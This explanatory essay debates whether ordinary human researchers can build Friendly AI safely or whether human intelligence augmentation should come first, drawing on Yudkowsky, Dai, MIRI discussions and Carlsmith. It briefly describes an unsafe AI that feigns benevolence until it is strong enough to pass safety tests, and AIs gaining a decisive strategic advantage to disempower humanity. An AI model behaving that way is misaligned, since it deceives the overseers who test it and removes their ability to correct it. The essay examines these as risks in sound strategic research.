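# Can Humans Build Friendly AI with Adequate Confidence, or Must Intelligence Augmentation Come First?

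## What the question is and what its terms mean

Friendly AI is the older name for aligned superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans whose aims are good for humanity and stay that way. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its builders ought to want it to have. Some researchers think people of present ability can learn enough to build a Friendly AI and have good reason to expect it to be safe when they switch it on. Others suspect this is too hard for unaided humans, in which case someone should first make people smarter and let those people build the AI.

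The dispute is about whether very powerful AI or human intelligence augmentation should come first. If AI comes first, people of roughly today's ability will design it, check it and decide whether to launch it, and a bad enough mistake would mean that nobody smarter ever gets to try. If smarter people come first, the decision about AI is still open when they arrive. Waiting for them is also risky, because other builders may not wait. Which order is better depends on how hard it is to build Friendly AI, and nobody knows that. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, Wei Dai (2011) gave the hypothetical example that if building a Friendly AI took at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there would be little point in going for AI first. If a good team of ordinary researchers could do it, spending years producing geniuses first would add unnecessary danger.

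### Friendly AI and unsafe AI

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it by behaviour: an AI able to make real-world plans should benefit humans and not harm them, however far it improves past the human level. He ruled out any safety measure that works only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed.

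By 2010 the definition of Friendly AI had moved from behaviour to motive. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) defines it as an AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". The change reflects a limit on what builders can guarantee. They might be able to promise what the AI is trying to bring about, but not how events will turn out. For example, inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might show you that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones, but not that it will beat Kasparov.

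Yudkowsky and colleagues used Gandhi to explain why we might expect good motives to last. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI that can correctly foresee the effects of changing itself should likewise turn down changes to its aims, but foreseeing them correctly every time is hard. When it fails, the result can be value drift, an unintended change in what a mind cares about as it grows more capable or as someone modifies it. Human minds can drift too, including enhanced ones. The 2010 paper describes an AI making a million changes to its own code, one after another, none of which can be allowed to be catastrophic. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's aims, the aims would have only about a 37% chance of surviving the whole series. To keep the total risk under one in a thousand, the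 risk per change would have to be about one in a billion.

"Good for humanity" is also hard to define. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) asked readers to imagine that the ancient Greeks had built the first such machine and fixed their own values in it, including their acceptance of slavery. Present values presumably have faults too. One proposal is therefore to give the AI a procedure for working out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser, though the builders would still have to get that procedure right.

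An unsafe AI is comparably powerful, but its aims are not good for humanity or do not stay good, whatever its builders intended. Older texts call it "unfriendly AI". It need not be malicious. In Muehlhauser and Bostrom's example, a machine whose only final goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would still have a use for the resources people live on. According to MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a superintelligence with the kind-sounding goal of maximising human happiness might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world they would like. A weak AI with bad aims would often do best by pretending to be benevolent until it was strong, so an unsafe AI could pass the same tests as a Friendly one.

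The terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" do not cover every possible machine. A commenter under Dai's post called the term "unfriendly AI" a clever rhetorical technique, and described a system that finds the inputs which maximise any given mathematical function. Such a system could help to cure diseases without having any goals about the world, and so would be neither friendly nor unfriendly. The complaint is fair, and it matters to anyone who hopes to use limited AI systems as research assistants. It is a separate question whether such a system would remain without goals as its makers extended it.

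A self-improving AI is one that can redesign itself or build more capable successors. The idea goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length. Good argued that a machine better than every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later literature is about that condition. The speed of the process is uncertain because each improvement makes further improvements easier to find, but the easy ones are found first. Yudkowsky and colleagues described both effects and expected the process to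 be fast.

### Intelligence augmentation

Intelligence augmentation, which some authors call amplification or enhancement, is any method that gives people much greater problem-solving ability. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the idea very broadly to include networks, group software and human-computer chess teams. He thought that a PhD with a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. People who want augmentation before AI usually mean the more drastic step of changing the thinkers themselves.

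The candidates vary widely. Embryo selection means choosing among embryos by a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Drugs, surgery or genetic changes might raise the ability of people already alive, and a brain-computer interface would link the brain directly to a machine. Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it thinks as the original did. An emulation would not start out any cleverer than its original, but it could run faster, and its operators could copy it. MIRI's FAQ describes one running at a million times normal speed and gives the result as more than 31 years of human thinking per second. The correct figure is just under twelve days, which would still allow a lot of research. Reaching 31 years per second would take a billionfold speed-up.

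### The first critical try

The first critical try is the first launch of an AI so powerful that nobody could correct a failure afterwards. Engineers normally learn from failures. When a bridge falls, investigators find out why, and the next bridge is better. This method works only if people survive the failure and can build again.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to define a "first critical try" in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He tied it to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage" over humanity, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. On this account, the AI's position in the world makes a try critical. The builders might pass that point without a launch, or without noticing.

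Critics have accused Yudkowsky of inferring that researchers can learn nothing before that point, which does not follow. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects several of these objections. The AI researcher Sam Marks says that the framing "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries". Another objection is that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give researchers something to catch and study. Carlsmith adds that humans do sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to the real one. He thinks much of the worry comes from the idea that AI allows no such rehearsal. If a system behaves well while humans can still switch it off, that is evidence about how it behaves in that situation, which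 differs from the critical try. The phrase "first critical try" doesn't settle how much the two situations differ, which is an empirical question.

### How sure is sure enough

Adequate confidence is justified confidence in an AI's safety that is high enough to make launching it the right choice. Because the confidence must be justified, a team that merely feels sure does not qualify. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, says that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". Adequate confidence does not require certainty. Yudkowsky's 2001 book described a perfect Friendly AI that creates zero risk and gives its programmers no cause for anxiety, but he presented it as an ideal to look at before making compromises. He added in a footnote that a programmer who felt no anxiety would be very far from perfect.

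People read "high enough" in two ways, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same machine. On the first reading, developers should launch it only if the chance of catastrophe is below a fixed figure, say one in a thousand. On the second, they should launch it if doing so is less likely to end in catastrophe than holding back.

Let *p* be the chance that launching ends in catastrophe. If the team holds back, *r* is the chance that someone else launches first, *u* is the chance that the rival's launch ends in catastrophe, and *s* is the chance of catastrophe if nobody else launches first and a better-prepared team launches later. The risk of holding back is *ru* + (1 − *r*)*s*, and a launch meets the comparative bar when *p* is smaller than that.

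As a hypothetical example, the team believes its AI has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the team waits, rivals have a 50% chance of launching first, and their AI would have a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they don't launch first, the team could launch later, better prepared, with a 5% risk. Waiting therefore carries a 47.5% risk, so under the comparative bar the team should launch, even though its 30% risk is 300 times the fixed bar's limit. If governments enforced a ban well enough to cut the rivals' chance to 2%, the risk of waiting would fall to about 7%, and the same team with the same AI should wait.

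The comparative reading is the better guide to what a team should do, since holding back also carries risk. But a team that believes the worst of its rivals can use this reading to excuse almost anything, and every team in a race can reason that way at once. The fixed bar is harder to abuse in this way, but it sometimes requires a careful team to stand aside for a careless one. Writers often don't say which they mean. When Dai, in the comments under his post, considered researchers who could not attempt a Friendly AI "without creating unacceptable risk", he didn't say what he was comparing the risk with.

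### Four claims that people run together

"Humans can't build Friendly AI" can mean at least four things.

It can mean that the problem has no solution, so that no mind could build a very powerful AI whose aims stay good. This is a much stronger claim than the better-known pessimists make. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), for example, Yudkowsky wrote that none of the difficulties he listed was impossible even for human science to solve, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

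The claim that humans cannot build friendly AI with adequate confidence can mean that a solution exists but is beyond human ability, as calculus is beyond a dog. It can also mean that humans could find a solution but could not know it was correct. They might have a correct design and several wrong ones that look just as good, with no way to tell them apart without switching one on.

It can also mean that humans could find the solution and recognise it, but not before someone launches an unsafe AI. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the history of neural networks. For decades most networks used a complicated curve, the sigmoid, to set the output of each artificial neuron, and it worked badly in networks with many layers. A far simpler rule, which outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, works much better, but the field took decades to discover, test and adopt it. He thinks that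 the equivalent tricks for alignment may be just as simple, and that researchers won't have them before the first critical try.

The claims about ability and about time are especially easy to confuse. Dai suggested that building Friendly AI requires a minimum level of intelligence, which humans may not reach. A commenter replied that knowledge accumulates, and that a species barely smart enough to invent windmills would eventually build space shuttles if its civilisation lasted. Dai answered that he meant within a limited time, a hundred years at most, and the commenter then found him easier to agree with. Dai still thought that some level of ability might get a species to windmills and no further, but much of the disagreement had been about how much time to allow.

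The remedies differ accordingly:

| If the truth is that… | Would more time help? | Would smarter people help? |
|---|---|---|
| no solution exists | No. The only safe course is never to launch | Only by proving it |
| a solution exists but humans can't find it | Not by itself | Yes, if they are smart enough |
| humans can find it but can't tell that they have | Only if it brings better ways of checking | Yes, if they are better at checking as well as at inventing |
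| humans can do both, but too slowly | Yes | Yes, if they arrive before the deadline |

### How the argument developed

Vinge's 1993 essay presented augmentation as a route to superhuman intelligence separate from AI, and very likely an easier one. He had hoped to show that it was also safer, but admitted that he couldn't. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was a book-length attempt to work out how to build friendly AI directly. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2007) compared the two routes and defended working on AI directly, partly because waiting might be fatal.

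Dai replied in a 2011 post on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky had started, arguing for making people smarter first. He reported that Justin Shovelain had independently circulated a paper with the same conclusion to about two dozen people, most of whom more or less agreed, and he was surprised that so few would speak up for the other side. A series on the forum, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, listed open questions in the dispute, including how hard Friendly AI is, whether to push for brain emulation, how difficult it would be to stabilise the world so that the work could go slowly, and which problems an AI could solve for its makers. The exchange continued into 2013. By 2025 Yudkowsky, who had been the best-known advocate of the direct route, had changed sides. That year he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide halt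 to building superintelligence and names augmenting human intelligence as one way forward in the meantime.

People have taken three positions on this question. The AI-first strategy is for researchers of present human ability to work on Friendly AI directly. The augmentation-first strategy is to delay powerful AI until augmented people can work on it. AI-assisted alignment research uses less powerful AI systems to do much of the work of aligning more powerful ones. One of Dai's commenters sketched this third strategy in 2011, proposing that AIs with an IQ of 100 help develop the theory before anyone builds one with an IQ of 150.

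## The case for building Friendly AI directly

People who wanted to build AI first mostly thought that somebody would build very powerful AI before anyone knew how to make people much smarter, so humans of ordinary ability would have to deal with it whether or not they were ready. They rarely said that building Friendly AI would be easy. Yudkowsky set out this view in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008).

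He sorted plans by how many people have to cooperate. A small group can carry out a local plan with its own money and effort. A majoritarian plan needs most people to go along with it, and a unanimous plan fails if a single party defects. He thought it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to bring about global political change, and he classed halting a dangerous technology as a unanimous plan, which he considered impossible. Building a Friendly AI could be a local plan because he expected sharp jumps in intelligence, so that the first mind past some threshold would largely settle what happened next, much as humans did by getting slightly ahead of chimpanzees. A team would then have to get Friendly AI right only once and in one place, but on the first attempt and before a more careless team finished.

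Yudkowsky answered the objection that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own by arguing that engineers don't have to predict arbitrary systems. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does even something as simple as multiplication, but chips multiply reliably because their designers stick to designs they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will hold 30 tons, with some margin. The builders of a Friendly AI would need to understand only their own AI, but understand it thoroughly. He compared early AI researchers, who had no good grounds for expecting a layered neural network to be intelligent, to alchemists. He feared that later researchers would accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding the whole, much as natural selection accumulates mutations, and would be just as vaguely sure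 that the result was friendly. In his view, wrongly believing that you have built a Friendly AI is deadly, while not knowing how to build one isn't, provided you know that you don't know.

### The 747 and the bird

Before asking whether augmentation should come first, Yudkowsky asked whether it could, so that he wouldn't grow attached to an option that might not exist. He deliberately considered an extreme case, in which scientists scan and emulate a person's brain and then upgrade the emulation until it is far smarter than any human. Simulating a brain faithfully, including its biological accidents, takes much more computing power than the brain itself has. Instruments good enough for the scan would already have given neuroscientists years of detailed pictures of neural circuits. Nobody could upgrade the emulation without knowing what its parts do and how they contribute to intelligence.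 So by the time anyone could do all this, AI builders would have had more than enough computing power, and probably enough cognitive science, to build an AI.

Yudkowsky compared building Friendly AI to building a Boeing 747 from raw materials, and augmenting human intelligence to enlarging a living bird until it is the size of a 747. Enlarging the bird would still require learning aerodynamics, even though the bird already flies, because you can't scale up whatever makes it fly until you know what that is. Yudkowsky thought that building the 747 would prove easier, and that a Friendly AI could enhance people afterwards, just as the 747 could then upgrade the bird.

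The analogy works well against upgraded brain emulations but less well against methods that need little understanding, such as embryo selection. Breeders have produced bigger birds for centuries without knowing aerodynamics. Embryo selection similarly relies on polygenic scores, which require a statistical link between genes and a trait but no theory of how brains think. Neural network developers also turned out not to need much theory, which supports Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would come first but undercuts his hope that its builders would understand it.

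Yudkowsky had a separate argument against milder enhancement. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 gives the world a kind of mind it already has, so it might be more useful to put the same effort into finding an extremely smart living person and setting them to work on the problem. Going beyond the best existing minds would add something new, but it would also push the brain outside the range in which its parts evolved to work, and even changing the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia. A mad or malicious augmented person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI of their own. Yudkowsky granted that a nice human starts out with the moral complexity that an AI's builders would have to supply, but he thought they could design an AI for stable self-improvement, with safety margins that the brain never evolved.

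This leaves out how many highly able people there could be. Ten thousand people as able as the best living researcher would be unprecedented, even if none of them surpassed the most able person so far.

### When holding back would help

Suppose everyone able to work on Friendly AI leaves the problem to augmented people. If AI is far harder than augmentation, the augmented people will arrive in plenty of time, and what the ordinary researchers did will hardly matter. If AI is easier, it will arrive while the researchers are still waiting, which could be fatal. Yudkowsky concluded that holding back could help only in a "relatively small region of possibility" and would otherwise be irrelevant or harmful.

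This argument is a reason to keep working on Friendly AI, but not a reason to neglect augmentation. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans built a Friendly AI first, but that anyone who wanted this would have to work hard to speed up augmentation. He had considered both fields at the start of his career and chose AI, mainly because he didn't expect enhancement to arrive in time. He feared that biology would be slow and that regulators would refuse to approve human experiments, and he added that even geniuses take years to learn their subject.

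He said he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmentation. He added that he might switch jobs if somebody found a technique that was easier and safer than AI and also powerful enough to matter.

### Could ordinary people learn enough?

The timing argument shows at most that unaided humans will have to try, and they could still fail. Yudkowsky ended the chapter with reasons for thinking it "possible for mere fallible humans to succeed" at Friendly AI. Stars, chemistry and life had all once seemed beyond science. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin wrote, wrongly, that the power of living things to direct the motion of matter was infinitely beyond scientific inquiry. But Yudkowsky thought humans could build Friendly AI only if intelligence stopped being a mystery to them and they built the AI as "the exact application of an exact art".

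Yudkowsky took seriously the objection from some critics that the problem was important but too early to work on. He believed that the necessary knowledge already existed, scattered across decision theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and several other fields, but that no curriculum brought it together. Outstanding work in any field seems to take about ten years of preparation. Mozart began composing symphonies at four but took another thirteen years to compose outstanding ones. Future researchers therefore had to start training long before anyone urgently needed them. He didn't think money could shorten this by much, because a sudden hundred million dollars would lead a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals to mention Friendly AI. He wanted multi-year grants for young people who had become interested without being paid to.

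Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, gave a more general reason for hope, which is that a species only has to be clever enough to take the next step and write it down. The example of windmills and space shuttles rests on the same idea. A competent student today can start from mathematics that took the best minds of several centuries to find.

This seems right but incomplete. It is a strong reason to reject the idea that a problem is out of reach just because nobody alive can see the whole solution. But science accumulates reliably because people check most steps before building on them. Friendly AI researchers can check proofs and experiment on weaker systems, but they can't fully test the final step in advance. Accumulating knowledge also takes time, and the people building unsafe AI can read the same papers.

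In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, doubted that only a large team with IQs above 200 could build Friendly AI while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unsafe AI with a few more decades of trial and error. He thought the second group could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they were trying to solve the right problems and weren't racing against the strictly easier task of building unsafe AI. If they failed, he expected the reason to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill more than a lack of IQ.

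The argument depends mostly on the two conditions. Counted from 2013, the range is 2063 to 2163. Purely as an illustration, if each year brings a 1% chance that somebody launches an unsafe AI, a project that needs 50 years has about a 61% chance of finishing first, and one that needs 150 years has about a 22% chance. If the yearly risk is 3%, the chances fall to about 22% and 1%. If the researchers also have only a 50% chance of working on the right problems, all four figures halve.

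Muehlhauser knew how much depended on the race. He tended to think, unhappily, that slower economic growth would improve the odds. A commenter who thought AI was only about a decade away replied that, if so, MIRI was taking entirely the wrong approach.

Ending the race would take something like a worldwide halt, which Yudkowsky had ruled out in his chapter. A 150-year halt would also leave time for augmentation. So the estimate supports the claim that augmentation may be unnecessary more strongly than it supports building Friendly AI directly while others are racing.

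### Why MIRI meant to build it itself

Yudkowsky had little faith that MIRI could leave others to build AI and publish safety results for them to use. In October 2013 he and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's plans with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching an AI project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, with results that would make its AI safe, because its designers would have to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning.

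Muehlhauser agreed, and had other reasons for turning to technical work. He expected that by trying to build safe systems, he would learn things about strategy that he couldn't learn from theorizing alone. Technical problems also attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and brought MIRI more attention from academics.

Steinhardt wasn't convinced that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical work researchers put into safety, the later in development they could add it. Nobody designs components such as visual object-recognition systems with safety in mind or can say exactly what goes on inside them, but Amodei doubted that using them would necessarily make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He was happy to include a well-understood learning algorithm in a Friendly AI, provided that it only formed beliefs and did not control how the AI changed itself. But he thought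 you probably couldn't add a Friendly design to a powerful system already built from such parts.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected to this order of work in 2008, in the comments under Yudkowsky (2008), *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that solved it first was unlikely to win. MIRI was one small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a module to add later, because doing the right thing "is the AI". Nesov added that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that your plan leads somewhere good. Both replies are sound, but neither answers Legg's point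 about the race. Another commenter concluded that if Legg was right, everyone was doomed.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), offered a more modest defence, that the institute might do useful work even if it never built anything. According to the critique, Yudkowsky seemed to be rebuilding logic, decision theory, ethics and several other subjects mostly from scratch, which amounted to "a lot of impossibles". But no other organisation was really working on a formal theory of Friendliness, and people actually building AI were perhaps better placed to make their own designs safe.

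### The argument over a "medium" chance

In 2013 a LessWrong user asked what supported Yudkowsky's claim that MIRI had a medium probability of success. In the discussion, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky said he based the estimate mainly on neglect, since hardly anyone else seemed to be doing the work. He argued that people would expect progress on an ordinary mathematical problem once someone paid researchers to work on it, and he saw no reason to expect less for Friendly AI just because it mattered more. Success meant building a Friendly AI, though he wouldn't consider his life wasted if others finished MIRI's work.

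A commenter called Furcas replied that he accepted the work could make progress but doubted it would succeed. He argued that there is only one chance, that rivals are working on something easier, and that being 80% of the way there is worth nothing if everyone dies first. I think this was the best point in the exchange, because an extra researcher may add a lot to a neglected project, but neglect is little evidence of whether the project will finish.

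Yudkowsky declined to give a number, saying that impossible-looking things sometimes get done and that he didn't know how to estimate the chance of that in advance. He pointed to unlikely things he had already done, such as writing a hugely popular Harry Potter fan fiction that drew mathematical Olympiad medallists to MIRI. Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, countered that overconfidence is common among both failed and successful entrepreneurs, and that Yudkowsky's record also included abandoned projects. He added that even an achievement on the scale of von Neumann's or Einstein's wouldn't make success at Friendly AI probable.

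Shulman nevertheless thought MIRI worth funding, just as donors are right to support laboratories working on a malaria vaccine even though most won't invent one. He believed that MIRI had reduced the risk of catastrophe, though by less than ten percentage points, and noted that even a 10% chance of averting one would be worth trillions of dollars. He also asked when the money would do the most good. He asked whether someone in 1960 should prefer ten smart people working on Friendly AI until 1980, or a billion dollars, a large movement, and teams working on Friendly AI, brain emulation and cognitive enhancement from 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both.

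The discussion gave no basis for "medium" odds, but it included a decent case for funding the work even if the odds are much lower, provided the work does no harm.

### Dai's reply: direct work can do harm

Dai didn't accept that condition. In his 2011 post he had pointed out that Yudkowsky's "small region" argument treats all AI as equally difficult to build. Unsafe AI may be about as hard as augmentation, and Friendly AI much harder than either. In that case, working directly on Friendly AI diverts effort from augmentation, and any ideas that leak help people building unsafe AI.

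In a hypothetical case, unsafe AI and augmentation are both 40 years away and Friendly AI is 100 years away. Direct work brings Friendly AI forward to 80 years, which is still too late, and leaks from that work bring unsafe AI forward to 37. Augmentation then arrives three years after the catastrophe. If the same people had instead worked on augmentation and brought it forward to 35 years, augmented people would have had five years to act. Five years might not be enough, but it is better than arriving late. Holding back therefore helps in more cases than Yudkowsky allowed, and how many more depends on how much harder safe AI is to build than unsafe AI.

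Dai argued in the 2013 discussion that the problems MIRI had chosen, such as decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty, would also help someone build an unsafe AI, and that the later stages of the work might create one directly. Yudkowsky was unconvinced that the work could reasonably have a net negative effect. He thought researchers should mostly keep results that would speed up AI to themselves, and he couldn't see how a planet would survive without something like MIRI. Dai replied that every AI researcher is unconvinced that their own work does harm.

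Muehlhauser suggested keeping the work secret, either with security like that of the Manhattan Project or with a team small enough for one person to fund discreetly. Dai replied that attackers have the advantage in information security, and that a small hidden team would struggle to recruit and would have fewer people to catch a fatal mistake. He preferred to push for intelligence enhancement, possibly through a government that used it on a large scale to gain an unbeatable technological lead. He also favoured research on strategy, warnings about the dangers of AI, and work on questions such as consciousness and ethics that seemed unlikely to bring AI closer.

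One defender of direct work accepted much of this. He estimated the chance of never solving Friendly AI at roughly 95% if people worked on it before brain emulation arrived, and 97% if they didn't. That two-point difference would be an enormous benefit given the stakes, but a small mistake about leaks or diverted effort would cancel it. He reported that Nesov also thought the chance of beating unsafe AI was tiny and still wanted the research to go ahead.

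### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky liked augmentation long before he recommended it as a strategy. On 9 December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement, and that he would give them all his ideas if someone provided at least a hundred million dollars a year and got past the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration. But he added that nobody was paying enough attention for that to happen, and that computers kept getting faster.

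Late in 2002 Yudkowsky also realized that building Friendly AI was harder and more dangerous than he had thought. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalled that even after he took up Friendly AI, he didn't emotionally believe it could fail. By 2008 he did, and held that researchers who weren't ready should say so and stop. He still thought humans could do the work. He had drafted the chapter with the 747 in August 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006), and he published it in 2008 with its hopeful ending. In 2013 he was still telling Karnofsky's group that MIRI should build Friendly AI.

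When he wrote *AGI Ruin* in 2022, Yudkowsky no longer expected researchers to find what they needed before the first critical try. He complained that nobody knew what was going on inside the huge arrays of numbers in a modern neural network, so the field was far from the exact art he had asked for. He wasn't yet calling for a halt, since he listed among the difficulties that the world can't simply decide not to build such AI. In 2025 he and Soares called for a worldwide halt, with augmentation as one way forward while it lasted.

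He seems to have changed two premises between these statements. He stopped believing that a small team of ordinary humans could solve the problem in the time available, though he still thought human science could solve it eventually. He also came to see a worldwide halt as worth fighting for, after once ruling it out because it needed everyone's cooperation. He didn't need to change his view that AI is quicker to build than much smarter people. The 2008 argument against waiting assumed that AI development would continue in the meantime, and a halt that held would make that assumption false. Someone who shares his later pessimism about researchers but thinks a halt is impossible can't rely on augmentation unless it arrives before unsafe AI does.

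## The case for making researchers smarter first

Wei Dai's 2011 version of the argument for augmentation is the easiest to follow. He assumed that humanity will eventually want at least one Friendly superintelligence, whether built from scratch or reached by improving human minds. He didn't expect a world with nothing smarter than humans to last for billions of years. Without a Friendly superintelligence, either an unsafe one would probably appear or civilisation would collapse.

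Yudkowsky had made a similar point in his 2008 chapter by imagining people who never age. Each of them would still have a fatal accident eventually, and to live a million years they would need a yearly risk of death close to zero. Likewise, humanity would have to keep its yearly risk of extinction below about seven in ten million to have even a 50% chance of lasting a million years. Yudkowsky didn't believe that minds with the usual human mix of foolishness and wisdom could manage this, and he gave the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of a close call. He was arguing for AI, but his argument supports augmentation just as much, because it shows only that minds like today's can't stay in charge indefinitely.

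One of Dai's commenters asked why anyone needed a superintelligence, since a group of people with IQs of about 250 might cure ageing, end scarcity and settle space by themselves, then develop AI slowly. If that's right, the case for augmentation is stronger, because the most dangerous step, building a superintelligence, could wait.

### Barely smart enough

Dai then argued that there must be some minimum intelligence, *F*, below which people have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI, and a similar minimum, *U*, for building an unsafe superintelligence. *F* can't be lower than *U*, because a Friendly AI is a powerful AI that has to meet a further requirement. Dai thought it would be surprising if the two were equal, so *F* is probably higher. Humans seemed to him to be only just above *U* at best, so they probably fall short of *F*.

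The argument depends heavily on the claim that humans are "only just" smart enough to build unsafe AI. Suppose that on some scale *U* is 100 and *F* is 110. A team that scores 101 can build only unsafe AI, but a team that scores 120 can build either kind. To conclude that humans can't build Friendly AI, you need to know that the gap between the thresholds is bigger than the margin by which humans clear the lower one.

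Dai described his view of the margin as a feeling, and some readers didn't share it. One counted probability theory, utility theory and the formal theory of causality among the inventions of the last 500 years. Even if people made only one such breakthrough per century from now on, he couldn't see them as barely able to build AI after five more. Dai again answered with his hundred-year limit, since over a longer period brain emulation or augmentation would probably arrive without anyone pushing for it. Another reader pointed out that humans seem barely smart enough to do many things when those things first become possible. The Wright brothers barely got off the ground in 1903, and nobody could tell from that flight how far aeroplanes would eventually go.

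In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat existing AI companies as quite capable of building something fatal, and mention 2028 and 2032 as examples of when it might happen. If they are right, humans clear *U* fairly comfortably, and the fact that *F* is higher than *U* is now much weaker evidence about whether humans can reach *F*. Part of that margin comes from faster computers and published methods, which lower *U* without necessarily lowering *F*. Either way, learning much about *F* requires evidence about alignment itself, not just about how people are doing with *U*.

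Dai also replied to readers who thought smarter people would come too late. He agreed that they might, but thought Friendly AI was likely to come too late as well. He argued that Friendly AI can never be easier to build than unsafe AI. Making people smarter might turn out to be easier than building unsafe AI, because the difficulty of the two isn't linked in that way.

### Why a little augmentation could be dangerous

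A team well below *U* that tries to build a Friendly AI will fail to build anything powerful, so it will waste its time but probably not kill anyone. A team between *U* and *F* can build a powerful AI but can't make it Friendly, so any AI it launches will be unsafe. A team above *F* can build a Friendly AI. As ability rises, the risk of an accident therefore goes from low to high and back to low. Dai described the shape of this curve as an inverted U.

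Real thresholds wouldn't be sharp. Let *b* be the chance that a team succeeds in building a powerful AI and launches it, and let *f* be the chance that the AI is Friendly if it does. The chance of an unsafe launch is then *b*(1 − *f*), and the chance of a Friendly one is *bf*. Both *b* and *f* rise with ability, but *b* rises earlier. With some invented figures, the curve looks like this:

| Ability of the team | *b* | *f* | Chance of an unsafe launch | Chance of a Friendly launch |
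|---|---|---|---|---|
| well below *U* | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| about *U* | 50% | 2% | 49% | 1% |
| between *U* and *F* | 90% | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| about *F* | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| well above *F* | 100% | 98% | 2% | 98% |

This is awkward for advocates of augmentation. If today's best researchers are at about *U*, as Dai thought, a modest boost moves them into the worst row of the table. Their chance of building a Friendly AI rises from 1% to 9%, but their chance of causing a catastrophe rises from 49% to 81%. A team that starts well below *U* is harmless, and the same boost makes it dangerous.

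Whether the boost is still worthwhile depends on what happens if the team doesn't try. If someone else is certain to launch an unsafe AI, a 9% chance of a good outcome is better than a 1% chance, and the extra accidents only replace a catastrophe that would have happened anyway. If a halt on AI development is holding, the boosted team is the main danger, and its members should stay away from AI until they or their successors are much more capable. So anyone who relies on Dai's thresholds has a reason to want large increases in ability and to keep people from launching an AI before reaching them.

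Advocates tend to aim high, though they disagree about how high. Dai had in mind many people at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, which he equated with an IQ of 180 or more. If IQ scores followed the usual bell curve that far out, about 400 such people would already be alive. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) sets the goal at many people seven standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 205. Only one person in a trillion would naturally reach that level, so probably nobody alive has.

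Benson-Tilsen bases his target of seven standard deviations on the premise that handling powerful AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that no one now alive could solve in the few decades available. Exceeding everyone in a population of eight billion requires ability rarer than one in eight billion, and seven standard deviations is well beyond that. He would stop there because changing how humans come into being has its own risks. But the target is based on the size of the population, and nobody has measured how difficult the problem is. *F* could be well below the target, in which case Dai's 400 people may already include enough talent, or far above it.

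A commenter asked Dai for evidence that researchers as able as von Neumann would do much better at Friendly AI. As a test, he proposed that they should be at least twice as likely to get it right, given that they built a powerful AI at all. He suspected that Dai overestimated the value of intelligence. Dai had no such evidence. He replied that if even those researchers couldn't attempt a Friendly AI without unacceptable risk, they would realise this and look for a more indirect route, provided they were at least as rational as people today.

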